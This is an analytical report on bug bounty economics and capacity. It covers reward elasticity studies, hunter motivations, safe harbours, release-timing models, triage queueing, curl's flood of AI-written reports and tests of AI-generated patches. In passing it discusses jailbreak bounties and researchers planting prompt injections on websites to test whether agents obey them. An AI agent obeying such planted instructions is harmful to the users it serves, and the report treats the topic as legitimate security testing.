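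One clear advantage of staff over competing outsiders is that a manager can coordinate them. A manager with 20 testers can give each a different part of the product, while 20 independent researchers may all start with the login page. In the $25,000 example, the developer expects to pay $12,500 whether the researchers spend 20 hours in total or 250, so the outsiders can expect no extra pay for hours spent duplicating each other's searches.

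Bounties look cheap compared with hiring engineers. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite an analysis of public programmes on HackerOne and Bugcrowd which found that the average programme cost $85,000 a year, less than two software engineers in the UK. It uncovered 156 distinct vulnerabilities, at about $545 each. But the $85,000 excludes platform subscriptions, programme management and the staff time spent sifting reports, so the full cost of each valid finding is considerably higher.

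### What a larger reward buys

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main programme for the first time in about a decade, which provided an unusually good test of the effect of money. The maximum for a vulnerability in its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July, using 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people had reported. It also examined two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed.

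Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities reported divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the average reward doubles the number of vulnerabilities reported.

| Kind of vulnerability | Extra findings per month | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
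| Exceptionally good report | 3.2 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 product | 3.0 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The increase in total findings is the least certain result. Monthly findings rose from 35.4 to 48.3, but when Wang and colleagues fitted trends on either side of July 2024 and measured the jump between them, the estimate ranged from eight fewer findings a month to 28 more. The increase also disappeared when they excluded Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October.

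The increase in Tier 0 findings remained in both checks, but it started from only roughly one finding every three months, so the interval around its elasticity is very wide. Average payments are also a noisy measure of price, since they rose by 76% in the two comparison programmes without any change to the price list.

Some of the extra high-value findings seem to have come from researchers shifting their attention. The share of findings in Tier 2, the second-lowest tier, fell from about 29% to 14%. Researchers who had reported to the programme before the increase found more of the Tier 0 vulnerabilities and wrote more of the exceptional reports. The number of newcomers per month barely changed, but a small group were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers.

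Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across a bug while using a product and will report it if the reward is worth the effort. Professionals hunt bugs for income and go where the pay is best.

This would reconcile the Google results with those of Sridhar and Ng, who concluded that researchers care little about price. They used over 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between 2014 and 2020 and estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. By their estimates, doubling the average bounty brings in about half an extra valid report a month, for a typical programme that receives four. That is close to the 0.21 for all vulnerabilities at Google. Sridhar and Ng couldn't separate severe vulnerabilities from minor ones, and they acknowledge that this probably made researchers look less responsive than they are. HackerOne's programme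 managers told them that beginners were the least sensitive to price and the best researchers the most. (Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies believe that small bounties are enough.)

Large rewards therefore seem to work fairly well for getting better reports but poorly for getting more of them. Better reports could help with repairs, since Wang and colleagues say exceptional reports are often easier for engineers to turn into changes. But neither study measured how many of the reported vulnerabilities developers fixed, or how fast. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether Google's own engineers would have found the high-value vulnerabilities.

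Both studies concern ordinary software vulnerabilities. The July 2024 increase did not apply to Google's abuse programme, which covered its AI products until October 2025 and was one of the two comparison programmes. The best available information on AI flaws is what companies pay for them. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public prices for such flaws. Twenty priced them like any other vulnerability, nine paid more for them than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary vulnerability.

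If professionals choose work by what it pays, the relative size of a company's rewards also affects which flaws they look for. In spring 2026, OpenAI's top reward was far higher for a security flaw than for a safety flaw, so a professional who could find either would have needed a strong reason other than money to work on safety.

### Reasons to search that don't depend on winning

Bug hunting was a sideline for most participants in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023). Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues first asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work. They then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. More than half of the raters spent under ten hours a week on bug hunting, and 90 of the 115 who gave an income earned less than about $30,000 a year from it.

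A statistical model turned the ratings into a weight, π, for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates factor *j* above factor *k* is π*ⱼ*/(π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*). Money had the highest weight among the benefits of bug hunting, at 0.191, and learning was close behind at 0.170. A hunter would rate money above learning only 53% of the time, above legal protection 62% of the time, and above career benefits 68% of the time. Reputation ranked above only gifts such as T-shirts.

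Researchers who don't win the bounty can still learn from the search and enjoy it. A student who spends 30 hours on the $625 search and finds nothing may still have learned a technique she can use elsewhere. This could explain why people keep searching when the expected payment looks poor, and why overall numbers respond so weakly to the size of the bounty.

In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, a developer that gives researchers an extra $1,000 worth of recognition can cut its optimal bounty by $500, so they advise using public thanks and leaderboards to save money. The hunters gave reputation a low rating, so the saving may be small. However, the model's "reputation" includes better job prospects, which the hunters did value, so a developer that hires successful researchers may still be able to attract people with lower bounties.

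Unlike researchers who publish to force a repair, bounty hunters gave little weight to whether a particular programme allowed publication. But they rated access to other people's published reports as the third most useful feature of a bounty platform, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned from such reports. A single company can therefore forbid publication without losing many participants, but if every company did so, hunters would lose a source they learn from.

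Akgul and colleagues began recruiting participants in 2019, well before AI companies offered bounties for jailbreaks. Academics who study AI models probably care more about publication than those participants did, because academic careers depend on it. Anthropic's ban on publishing jailbreaks without its consent therefore probably makes its model safety bounty more appealing to people who want money or access than to people who need to publish. In the race model, the ban reduces *r*, and a developer imposing it may have to raise *p*.

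The hunters' biggest complaint, out of 16 challenges, was slow or missing responses from developers, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lower severity rating than the hunter expected. Slow repairs can also cost researchers money, because until the developer fixes a flaw, other people can spend days on duplicate reports that earn nothing. Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect of resolution time on the number of valid reports, although one would expect slow programmes to lose researchers.

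Seven of the interviewees thought that rewards should reflect a hunter's effort as well as the outcome. Some programmes have begun to do this. According to Sridhar and Ng, Google pays established researchers a retainer for taking part regularly and adds bonuses for results. Much like an employee, such a researcher can work on a hard problem that may produce no result and still be paid, but remains free to criticise the product from outside.

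### Legal protection

Many developers offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them if they follow the developer's rules, but employees rarely need one.

Fear of legal action can stop outside researchers from reporting flaws to the people who could fix them. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, in which nearly a quarter said they had held back a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. HackerOne sells disclosure programmes, so it has an interest in that result, but the researchers' caution is understandable.

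In the survey by Akgul and colleagues, legal protection ranked fourth in importance among ten benefits, but the threat of legal action ranked 15th among 16 challenges. These results are compatible if bounty programmes mostly protect the people who join them. The survey recruited active hunters, so it provides little evidence about people whom legal risk keeps out altogether.

Legal protection for outside researchers is uneven among AI companies. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies they studied, or a fifth, offer one; the 264 include companies with no reporting channel. Many policies also require researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming any, so researchers have to work out for themselves which laws their tests might break.

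Even a good safe harbour doesn't fully protect someone testing an AI system, because the promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who plants a prompt injection on another company's website, to see whether an AI agent will obey it, also needs that company's permission.

Outside researchers may face a more immediate risk of losing their accounts than of being sued. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a biological weapon looks much like someone who wants to build one to an automated monitoring system. The UK AI Security Institute was exempt from bans when it attacked OpenAI's safeguards. An independent researcher without an exemption could lose access to the model halfway through her work, even if the company had promised not to sue. Staff can test the same safeguards without risking a ban or a lawsuit, which is probably one of their largest advantages in finding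 jailbreaks.

### Who judges a report and who finishes the repair

Staff also decide what outsiders' findings are worth. At Google, for example, the company's security engineers assess a report's quality, severity and impact, and internal reviewers set the reward. Outsiders have a financial reason to present a flaw as serious, because rewards rise with severity. The staff assessing it may have reasons to rate it lower, since a severe flaw costs more, demands quicker work and may embarrass a colleague. The hunters' complaints about severity ratings fit this account, but hunters might also complain because they often overrate their findings. Having independent experts re-rate a sample of disputed reports would help to settle this, but nobody appears to have done so.

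An outside researcher can lose interest in a flaw once she is paid. She has no duty to check the repair, which matters a lot for jailbreaks because most filter updates fix them only partly. A developer can give her a reason to check by paying again for an attack that gets round the fix. Some of the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed considered the chance of such repeat payments when estimating a programme's worth.

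Repeat payments could, however, encourage researchers to withhold findings. Suppose a researcher knows three versions of a jailbreak. Reporting them together would earn her $5,000, but reporting each one after the developer has blocked the last would earn her $15,000. She therefore has a reason to hold two back, unless a rival is likely to report them first. A staff tester has no such incentive. Anthropic's rule of paying a single bounty for vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause removes the incentive to withhold, but it also removes much of the reward for testing a fix.

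Staff have to deal with any problems a fix causes. If a hurried filter update starts blocking students' questions about vaccines, the complaints go to the developer. This gives staff a reason to test properly, but also to put off a change that might break something. Outside researchers don't have to test the fix or handle the complaints, so they will tend to want a quick fix even when a slower one would be better.

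The main worry about internal testing is that staff answer to managers who want to release the product. A tester who finds a serious flaw two days before launch creates work for colleagues and may delay the release. He may describe the flaw more gently than an outsider would, or accept a mitigation he privately thinks is weak. Owning shares in the company could make him more or less candid, since he gains from a successful launch and loses from a disaster.

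All of this is plausible, but it is inference. Testing it would require evidence from inside AI companies, such as whether testers' bonuses depend on release dates, whether security teams can block a launch, and how often managers overrule them when they try. The documented delays don't settle the question, since they could result from poor incentives, too few engineers or disorganisation.

### Do bounties encourage earlier release?

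Gal-Or and colleagues use their basic model to predict that bounties lead to earlier release. In that model, a bounty makes the developer's most profitable release date earlier whenever the bounty is worth offering and both honest researchers and attackers have some chance of finding a vulnerability first.

In an invented example, a developer can release its product today, with a 10% chance that a severe vulnerability remains, or test for another week and reduce the chance to 8%. Waiting would cost $50,000 in lost sales. Without a bounty, attackers find a remaining vulnerability first 60% of the time, and the developer then loses $5 million. The developer waits, because the extra week reduces its expected loss by 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 million = $60,000, which is more than the lost sales.

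Now suppose that a $25,000 bounty reduces the attackers' share of wins to 40%. The extra week still makes a vulnerability less likely, but each remaining vulnerability costs less on average. The week is now worth 0.02 × (0.4 × $5 million + 0.6 × $25,000) = $40,300, so the developer releases today.

Users aren't necessarily worse off with a bounty in place of the extra week. The chance of a successful attack is 8% × 60% = 4.8% with the extra week and no bounty, and 10% × 40% = 4% with the bounty and no extra week. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a related model by Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in which a company that keeps testing after launch can release earlier, with more bugs, and still have fewer failures over the product's lifetime.

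The example assumes that the developer fixes a reported vulnerability before anyone exploits it. If repairs are slow and attackers exploit half of the privately reported vulnerabilities before they are fixed, the attackers' effective success rate under the bounty rises from 40% to 70%. The extra week is then worth $70,300, and the developer should wait after all.

| | No bounty, quick fixes | Bounty, quick fixes | Bounty, slow fixes |
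|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if a vulnerability remains | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Value of another week's testing | $60,000 | $40,300 | $70,300 |
| Better choice if delay costs $50,000 | Test | Release | Test |

In an extension of Gal-Or and colleagues' model, slow patching can also cancel the incentive to release early. They say the effect weakens if a delay costs the developer little. In practice, they see bounties as complementing internal testing rather than replacing it. The result comes from a mathematical model, not from data on the release dates of real products.

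The greater danger may be that a developer expects to fix flaws quickly but turns out to be slow. In the example, this developer would release today, and the chance of a successful attack would be 7%. If it had offered no bounty and expected slow fixes, it would have tested for another week and the chance would have been 6.4%. AI companies could easily make this mistake if they judge their speed by repairs to conventional code, which can take days, and then receive reports of flaws that need retraining.

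Bounties may also have little effect on release dates when other people bear most of the harm from a flaw. If the developer in the example would bear only $1 million of the damage from an attack, another week of testing would be worth $12,000 to it without a bounty. It would release today with or without a bounty. For a jailbreak that helps somebody build a weapon, the developer's share of the damage could be smaller still, and the pressure to keep testing would have to come from regulation, liability or the company's own principles.

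The argument also assumes that the bounty begins after release. Netscape's 1995 bounty and some of Anthropic's began before release. Gal-Or and colleagues mention that such bounties exist but are usually specialised and restricted, and their model doesn't cover them.

A bounty of this kind can make delaying a launch more attractive. If outside researchers help reduce the chance of a severe vulnerability from 10% to 6% in a week, instead of to 8%, that week is worth $120,000 to the developer that stands to lose $5 million. The developer might still launch sooner, because it would need fewer weeks to reach an acceptable level of risk. Either way, the product should be safer at release, provided the developer leaves enough time between the end of the bounty and the launch to fix what the researchers found.

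## Whether reports overload engineering teams

The time a developer needs between a bounty and a launch depends on how quickly its staff can deal with the reports. Triage, repair, testing and deployment each have their own capacity limit, and many reports drop out along the way because they are wrong, out of scope or duplicates. A team can therefore have far too much work at one stage and too little at the next.

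### What limits each stage

The triage load depends on the total number of reports, because staff have to read each one to judge whether it is any good, while the repair load depends on the number of distinct flaws. If twelve people report the saved-chats leak, triage staff read twelve reports but engineers write only one fix.

The testing load depends on how many changes the engineers make and how much each change could break. A new filter that runs on every conversation needs far more testing than a permission check on one page. Deployment often takes about the same amount of work whether a release carries one fix or fifty, so the main limit on deployment is how often the developer ships a release.

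In the long run, a team can't finish fixes faster than its slowest stage allows. If engineers can repair eight flaws a week but testers can check only five fixes, hiring more engineers lengthens the testers' queue.

### Why delays grow before a team reaches its limit

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time a report spends in triage:

*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

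where:

- *T* is the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its triage, in weeks.
- μ is the capacity, the number of reports the team can check in a week.
- λ is the average number of reports that arrive in a week.

For a team that can check 50 reports a week, the formula gives these results:

| Reports arriving per week | Average time in triage | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
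| 25 | 0.3 days | 1 |
| 40 | 0.7 days | 4 |
| 45 | 1.4 days | 9 |
| 48 | 3.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 7 days | 49 |
| Over 50 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

When reports increase by a fifth, from 40 to 48 a week, the average remediation time rises fivefold. Reports arrive unevenly, and a team with almost no spare time can't catch up after a busy day before the next busy day comes.

The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, the team takes them one at a time in order of arrival, and most are quick to check while a few take very long. It also assumes these conditions last long enough for the averages to settle. Real teams look at severe reports first and work on several at once, so the exact number of days it gives is not very reliable. The sharp rise in waiting time near the limit of the team's capacity is more reliable, and it is steeper when reports arrive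 in bunches.

Small teams take longer to triage reports than large teams that are equally busy. A team that can check 100 reports a week and receives 80 is as busy as one that can check 50 and receives 40, but its reports spend half as long in triage on average. This may be one reason volunteer projects complain more than large companies do about the number of reports they receive.

### When most reports are wrong

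Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week and normally receives 40, of which 15% are valid. It finds six real flaws a week and passes them to engineers who can repair eight. Then people start using AI models to write reports. The team now receives 120 a week, but only 5% are valid, so there are still six real flaws among them.

If the team picks 50 of the week's 120 reports at random to check, it finds an average of 2.5 real flaws. The engineers then have less than half as much work as before, even though triage is overloaded. After ten weeks, 700 reports remain unchecked, about 35 of which describe real flaws. If the team instead checked reports in order of arrival, a new report would by then wait 14 weeks to be checked.

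The result is different if the extra reports are as good as the old ones and the developer expands its triage team to match:

| Per week | Normal | Flood of poor reports | Flood of good reports, larger triage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arriving | 40 | 120 | 120 |
| Valid share | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Reports checked | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Real flaws reaching engineers | 6 | 2.5 | 18 |
| Flaws engineers can repair | 8 | 8 | 8 |
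| Growth in backlog | None | 70 unchecked reports | 10 unrepaired flaws |

A large number of poor reports can also make a company's repair statistics look better. By the same formula, an accepted flaw normally spends 3.5 days in repair. When only 2.5 flaws a week get through triage, the repair time falls to about 1.3 days. A developer that measures repair time from when it accepts a report would record faster fixes, even though reports of most real flaws remained unread.

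The example assumes that different people handle triage and repair. If the same people do both, disproving bad reports leaves them less time for fixes, so a large number of bad reports slows repair as well.

### Waiting for a release

A finished fix may have to wait for a release. If a developer releases updates at regular intervals and fixes are ready at random times, the average wait is half the interval. Releasing a retrained model every 12 weeks therefore adds an average of six weeks to the remediation time for flaws that can only be fixed with new weights. If the developer has to stop adding training examples four weeks before each release, the average rises to ten weeks.

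Irregular releases make finished fixes wait longer. If releases come every eight weeks, the average wait is four weeks. If the intervals alternate between four and 12 weeks, the average wait is five weeks, because more fixes are finished during the long intervals. Hiring more engineers doesn't shorten these waits. The developer has to release more often or use a measure that doesn't depend on a release, such as a filter.

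On 15 September 2026, an Anthropic employee using an AI scanner reported a vulnerability in curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It was one of curl's worst in years, and the maintainers confirmed it within hours. According to Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, they shortened the release cycle only from eight weeks to six because they didn't want to cause new mistakes by rushing. Users got the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. On the normal schedule, they would have waited about 43 days.

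Putting many fixes into one release also saves work, because the developer can test them together and users install one update. TechInformed reported that in September 2026 Microsoft delivered fixes for 723 Windows vulnerabilities in 32 cumulative updates, and fixes for 62 SQL vulnerabilities in a single update.

### Curl before and after its bounty

Curl also has one of the best public records of a team dealing with a very large number of reports, because Stenberg writes about it so often. That record covers ordinary software, not AI systems.

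Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* gives Stenberg's figures for the first wave. For years, more than 15% of the reports sent to curl were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 curl received twice as many reports as in 2024, but fewer than 5% were real. If the share in 2024 was still above 15%, the number of real vulnerabilities reported fell by at least a third. Stenberg added that the new reports were long and plausible, so each one took longer to disprove.

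CoClaw, an unsigned website, relays his July 2025 estimate that a report typically took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. At seven reports a week, the seven-person security team would spend 10.5 to 84 hours on them.

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would stop paying for reports on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poor ones. Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg wrote in a newsletter on 12 February that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to draw conclusions, and that poor AI-written reports had already reached the new inbox. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

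The number of reports then rose well above its old level, and their quality improved. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes Stenberg as saying in April that poor reports were no longer a problem, and adds that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 18 April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average. In late May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

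Stenberg says that many other open-source projects received the same flood of good AI-assisted reports at the time, which suggests that better AI tools were a large part of the reason the reports improved. Ending the bounty may also have improved them, but it didn't keep the total number down.

Better reports created more repair work for curl. In 2025 the many reports it received mainly strained triage, because they contained fewer real vulnerabilities. If the confirmed share in 2026 was at least as high as in 2024, four to five times as many reports meant at least four to five times as many vulnerabilities to repair. For each one, Stenberg checks the claim, judges its severity, writes a patch, works out when the mistake entered the code and writes a public advisory. He was already working 50-hour weeks, and wrote in May that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours.

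The number of confirmed curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication rose from 13 to 18 in one week, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026. Most of them could already have been repaired, because curl repairs all but the most serious vulnerabilities as soon as it can and holds the announcements until the next release. The number could therefore have grown even if the maintainers kept up with every repair.

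In July, curl accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers took holidays, reviewed features contributed by others, worked on neglected parts of the code and filled gaps in the documentation. Vulnerability reports had been crowding out this work, and a count of fixes for reported vulnerabilities would not include any of it. The break also delayed the next release by two weeks, so some finished fixes reached users later.

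By November 2026, most of what curl received from one AI scanner was correct but unimportant. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes an email listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic-run scanning service that curl had asked to join. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all and one as completely wrong. The batch was unusually accurate, but the 41 findings that needed attention still left the team with a lot of repair work, and 11 of the bugs were still open when he wrote about it.

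| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About twice the 2024 number | Under 5% | Triage |
| Spring 2026 | Four to five times the 2024 rate by late May | Above the 2024 level in April | Triage and repair |
| November 2026, one AI scan | 45 at once | 11%, and another 80% were ordinary bugs | Repair |

The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, about a third of all those it has recorded in thirty years. Almost none were severe, but each needed a fix and an advisory.

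### The same flood at larger organisations

HackerOne says curl isn't typical. Michiel Prins, one of its founders, told Computer Weekly that open-source projects have small teams with little to shield them from incoming reports, while most of HackerOne's customers have outside staff and AI tools that filter reports first. HackerOne sells that filtering, but the point is reasonable, because a company that can pay for more triage has less reason to let low-quality reports reach its engineers.

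Money hasn't fully protected large programmes from overload, though. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, and that most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports".

A short surge in reports can cause a long backlog. Suppose a team that can check 50 reports a week normally receives 40, but gets 160 a week for three weeks. It would end up with 330 unchecked reports. Once arrivals returned to normal, it could clear only ten of these a week, so catching up would take 33 weeks. Most teams would close many of these old, mostly worthless reports after a quick look rather than spend most of a year on them, and would dismiss some real vulnerabilities as a result.

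On 1 October, Google's bounty programme stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the company's open-source products, which include the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The programme still accepts reports about the supply chain, such as a way to tamper with the code before users receive it, so TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* was wrong to say that the company had paused all submissions.

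Google's problem was partly that it received irrelevant reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recounts Google's warning in March that some reports contained invented explanations, while others described real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. The second kind is hard to triage because the reporter is right about the code, so someone who knows the program well has to determine that the mistake doesn't matter.

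Duplicate reports add to the load even when every report is correct. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said in May that people using the same AI tools kept finding the same bugs, which had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Linux developers were spending their time forwarding messages and pointing out that someone had already fixed the problem. Because duplicates create almost no repair work, nearly all of this overload is in triage.

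Good reports wait in the same queue as bad ones. Shubham Shah, an experienced bug hunter cited by Help Net Security, says organisations now take much longer to review legitimate reports and act on them. He gives no figures, but the queue formula also predicts this delay unless a developer can recognise good reports before checking them.

### Backlogs after triage

The PHP team took 28 days to acknowledge reports of the two worst vulnerabilities patched in an October 2026 release. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. According to a timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz, which had used AI models in its search, reported the vulnerabilities on 24 August. The PHP team acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches 30 days later, on 21 October. The timeline doesn't give a reason for the delay, which could have been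 caused by other reports, holidays or a missed email.

Other projects could handle triage but not the number of repairs that followed. The PostgreSQL database project normally releases a new version in September. Willison writes that version 19 came out two months late in 2026, mainly because its developers had to deal with many AI-reported issues. As with curl's neglected features, other work was delayed, though the repairs themselves may have been prompt.

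Willison also quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years, and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. He says the work took up a huge amount of his time, even with AI tools to sort the reports and propose fixes.

Craig-Wood also had to wait for GitHub, which issues the CVE numbers for rclone's vulnerabilities. Getting a number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks. He releases the fix anyway, with a note that the number is pending, so the delay doesn't add to remediation time. But organisations that rely on CVE numbers to decide what to update may learn of the fix later. TechInformed reports that the CVE Program published 20,709 records in the second quarter of 2026, up more than 36% from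 the first quarter.

### Microsoft and Google also ship far more fixes

While some programmes were closing, the largest software companies released more fixes. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday each month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives the totals from April onwards, and TechRadar gives the March total.

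| 2026 release | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| March | 79 |
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |

These are press counts, which vary with what each source includes. Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026) lists 219 of its own vulnerabilities for June. *Microsoft's Biggest Patch Tuesday* (Paganini, 2026) puts September's total between 966 and 997, and notes that Microsoft had fixed another 204 earlier that month. Microsoft fixed about four times as many vulnerabilities from July to September as in the three months before, and the differences in counting don't affect that trend.

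Two versions of Google's Chrome browser together fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to TechSpot. Google has also started releasing Chrome more often, which shortens the wait for a release. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026) cites a count of more than 900 security fixes in Google's June patch batches.

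These numbers are strong evidence that a rich company can expand its capacity to repair, test and ship much faster than one might have guessed. A looser definition of a vulnerability doesn't seem to explain the rise, at least in its early months. Microsoft says in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) that it hasn't changed its criteria for deciding when a fix is necessary. It also says that automated checks help it judge severity and reproducibility sooner, so reports are in better shape when they reach engineers.

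However, the monthly totals don't show whether Microsoft also fixed vulnerabilities faster, because they don't include the date it learned of each one.

The totals are also a poor measure of outside reporting. Microsoft says that its own staff and tools found a greater share of May's vulnerabilities than in previous months. A company can schedule its own searches to suit its engineers and describe what it finds in the format they prefer, but it can't do that with outside reports. Both still take up the same engineers' time. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, claims that internal and external AI discoveries together have "completely overwhelmed" Google and are affecting how it handles Android fixes. GrapheneOS is not part of Google, and Keverenge reports its claim without independent evidence.

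Customers may also slow remediation, because a fix for software on their own machines protects them only once they install it. Krebs on Security suggested that home users wait a few days before installing July's 570 fixes, in case some made Windows unstable. A company with thousands of computers may need to test the updates for much longer.

### Patches written by AI models

If AI models can find vulnerabilities, they might also be able to repair them. The password-manager company 1Password tested this on six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software. Two were in AI products, Spring AI (a library for building AI applications) and Gemini CLI (Google's programming agent). Both faults were in conventional code.

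For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 1Password had OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches per vulnerability, with instructions that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the cause or the fix. It discarded 400 attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch, which left 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
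|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability with no harmful side effects | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

1Password had expected a success rate above 67%. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the model received only correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. Poor triage therefore makes AI repair worse by giving the model a mistaken diagnosis.

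More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were also fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. For Spring AI, both models often tried to neutralise certain characters in the user's input, when the proper repair was to replace the component that ran the input as code. This is much like a filter that blocks one reported jailbreak. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found the same problem in its own test, where some agents stopped a crash without correcting the mistake that caused it.

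The patches cost between about $2 and $3 each to generate and validate, so a clean one cost roughly $10. Identifying the clean patches is the larger expense. A team that needed six clean fixes a week would have to generate about 23 patches at this success rate. If an engineer needed two hours to judge each one, the team would spend 46 hours a week on review, so using AI to write fixes can move the bottleneck to testing them.

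1Password chose vulnerabilities whose repair involved several files or functions, so simpler ones should be easier to fix. It used the models' default settings, and critics told 1Password that its constraints might have held back the better tools. Both developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages will probably soon be out of date. But Anthropic agreed with the test's main lesson, saying that writing patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended that developers verify a patch by running the software, and that experts have the final say for now.

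People who use AI to repair software also keep humans in the process. In September 2026, Willison and a colleague had several AI models audit Datasette, a tool for publishing data, and then spent almost a week on the fixes. For most fixes, one person produced an automated test that exposed the problem and the other produced the repair, so two people examined each change. Google DeepMind (2025) had researchers review every patch from its CodeMender repair agent before submitting it to a project.

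Outsiders can do some of this work. In the project described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check AI findings before open-source maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits, the security firm that does much of the work, reported in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) that maintainers had already accepted 37 of its patches. Maintainers still have to review what they receive. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl and gave its maintainers 22 issues. By 12 June, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

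### AI companies' own programmes

Most of the reports that flooded curl, Google and the other projects were written by AI and concerned ordinary software. It is less clear how much programmes for flaws in AI systems have been affected. OpenAI is a Bugcrowd customer, but Bugcrowd's total doesn't show how many of the extra submissions went to OpenAI.

The older figures suggest a light load. Google received about 140 reports about generative AI in its first year, or fewer than three a week, but that year ended in 2024, well before the surge in reports. By spring 2026, OpenAI's security bounty had also rewarded fewer than three reports a week on average, but that excludes rejected reports, which could have taken up most of OpenAI's triage time. Anthropic's warning about duplicate reports of permission bypasses in Claude Code suggests that many people were reporting the same weakness to the company,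 as happened with Linux.

Reports about a model's behaviour could overload triage at a lower volume than reports about code. Anyone can use one model to attack another and submit hundreds of the resulting conversations. To check each one, the developer may have to run the prompt dozens of times and have an expert judge whether the answers are dangerous. Developers can automate the repeated runs and some of the grading, so they are likely to run short of experts who can tell whether a jailbreak is new and how much harm it could do.

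Repair might be easier to scale. Two hundred unrelated vulnerabilities in software need about two hundred changes, but a developer can add two hundred reported jailbreaks to a filter's training examples and update the filter once. Most of the remaining work is testing the new filter. If the developer retrains the model itself, none of the two hundred fixes takes effect until the new model is released.

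## What limits on reporting save and what they cost

A developer with more reports than it can check can hire more staff or try to receive fewer reports. Many programmes for ordinary software have recently tried to receive fewer by making reports harder, riskier or less profitable to submit. These limits help if they mostly deter people who send worthless reports, but they do harm if they deter someone who would have found a serious vulnerability before an attacker did.

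### What programmes have tried

In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and replaced cash with branded gifts for low-risk findings that lead only to small improvements. In July, GitHub (2026) lowered its public rewards to between $250 and $10,000 and created an invitation-only tier that pays three to four times as much. It also set a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. Newcomers can send up to four reports while they build a record.

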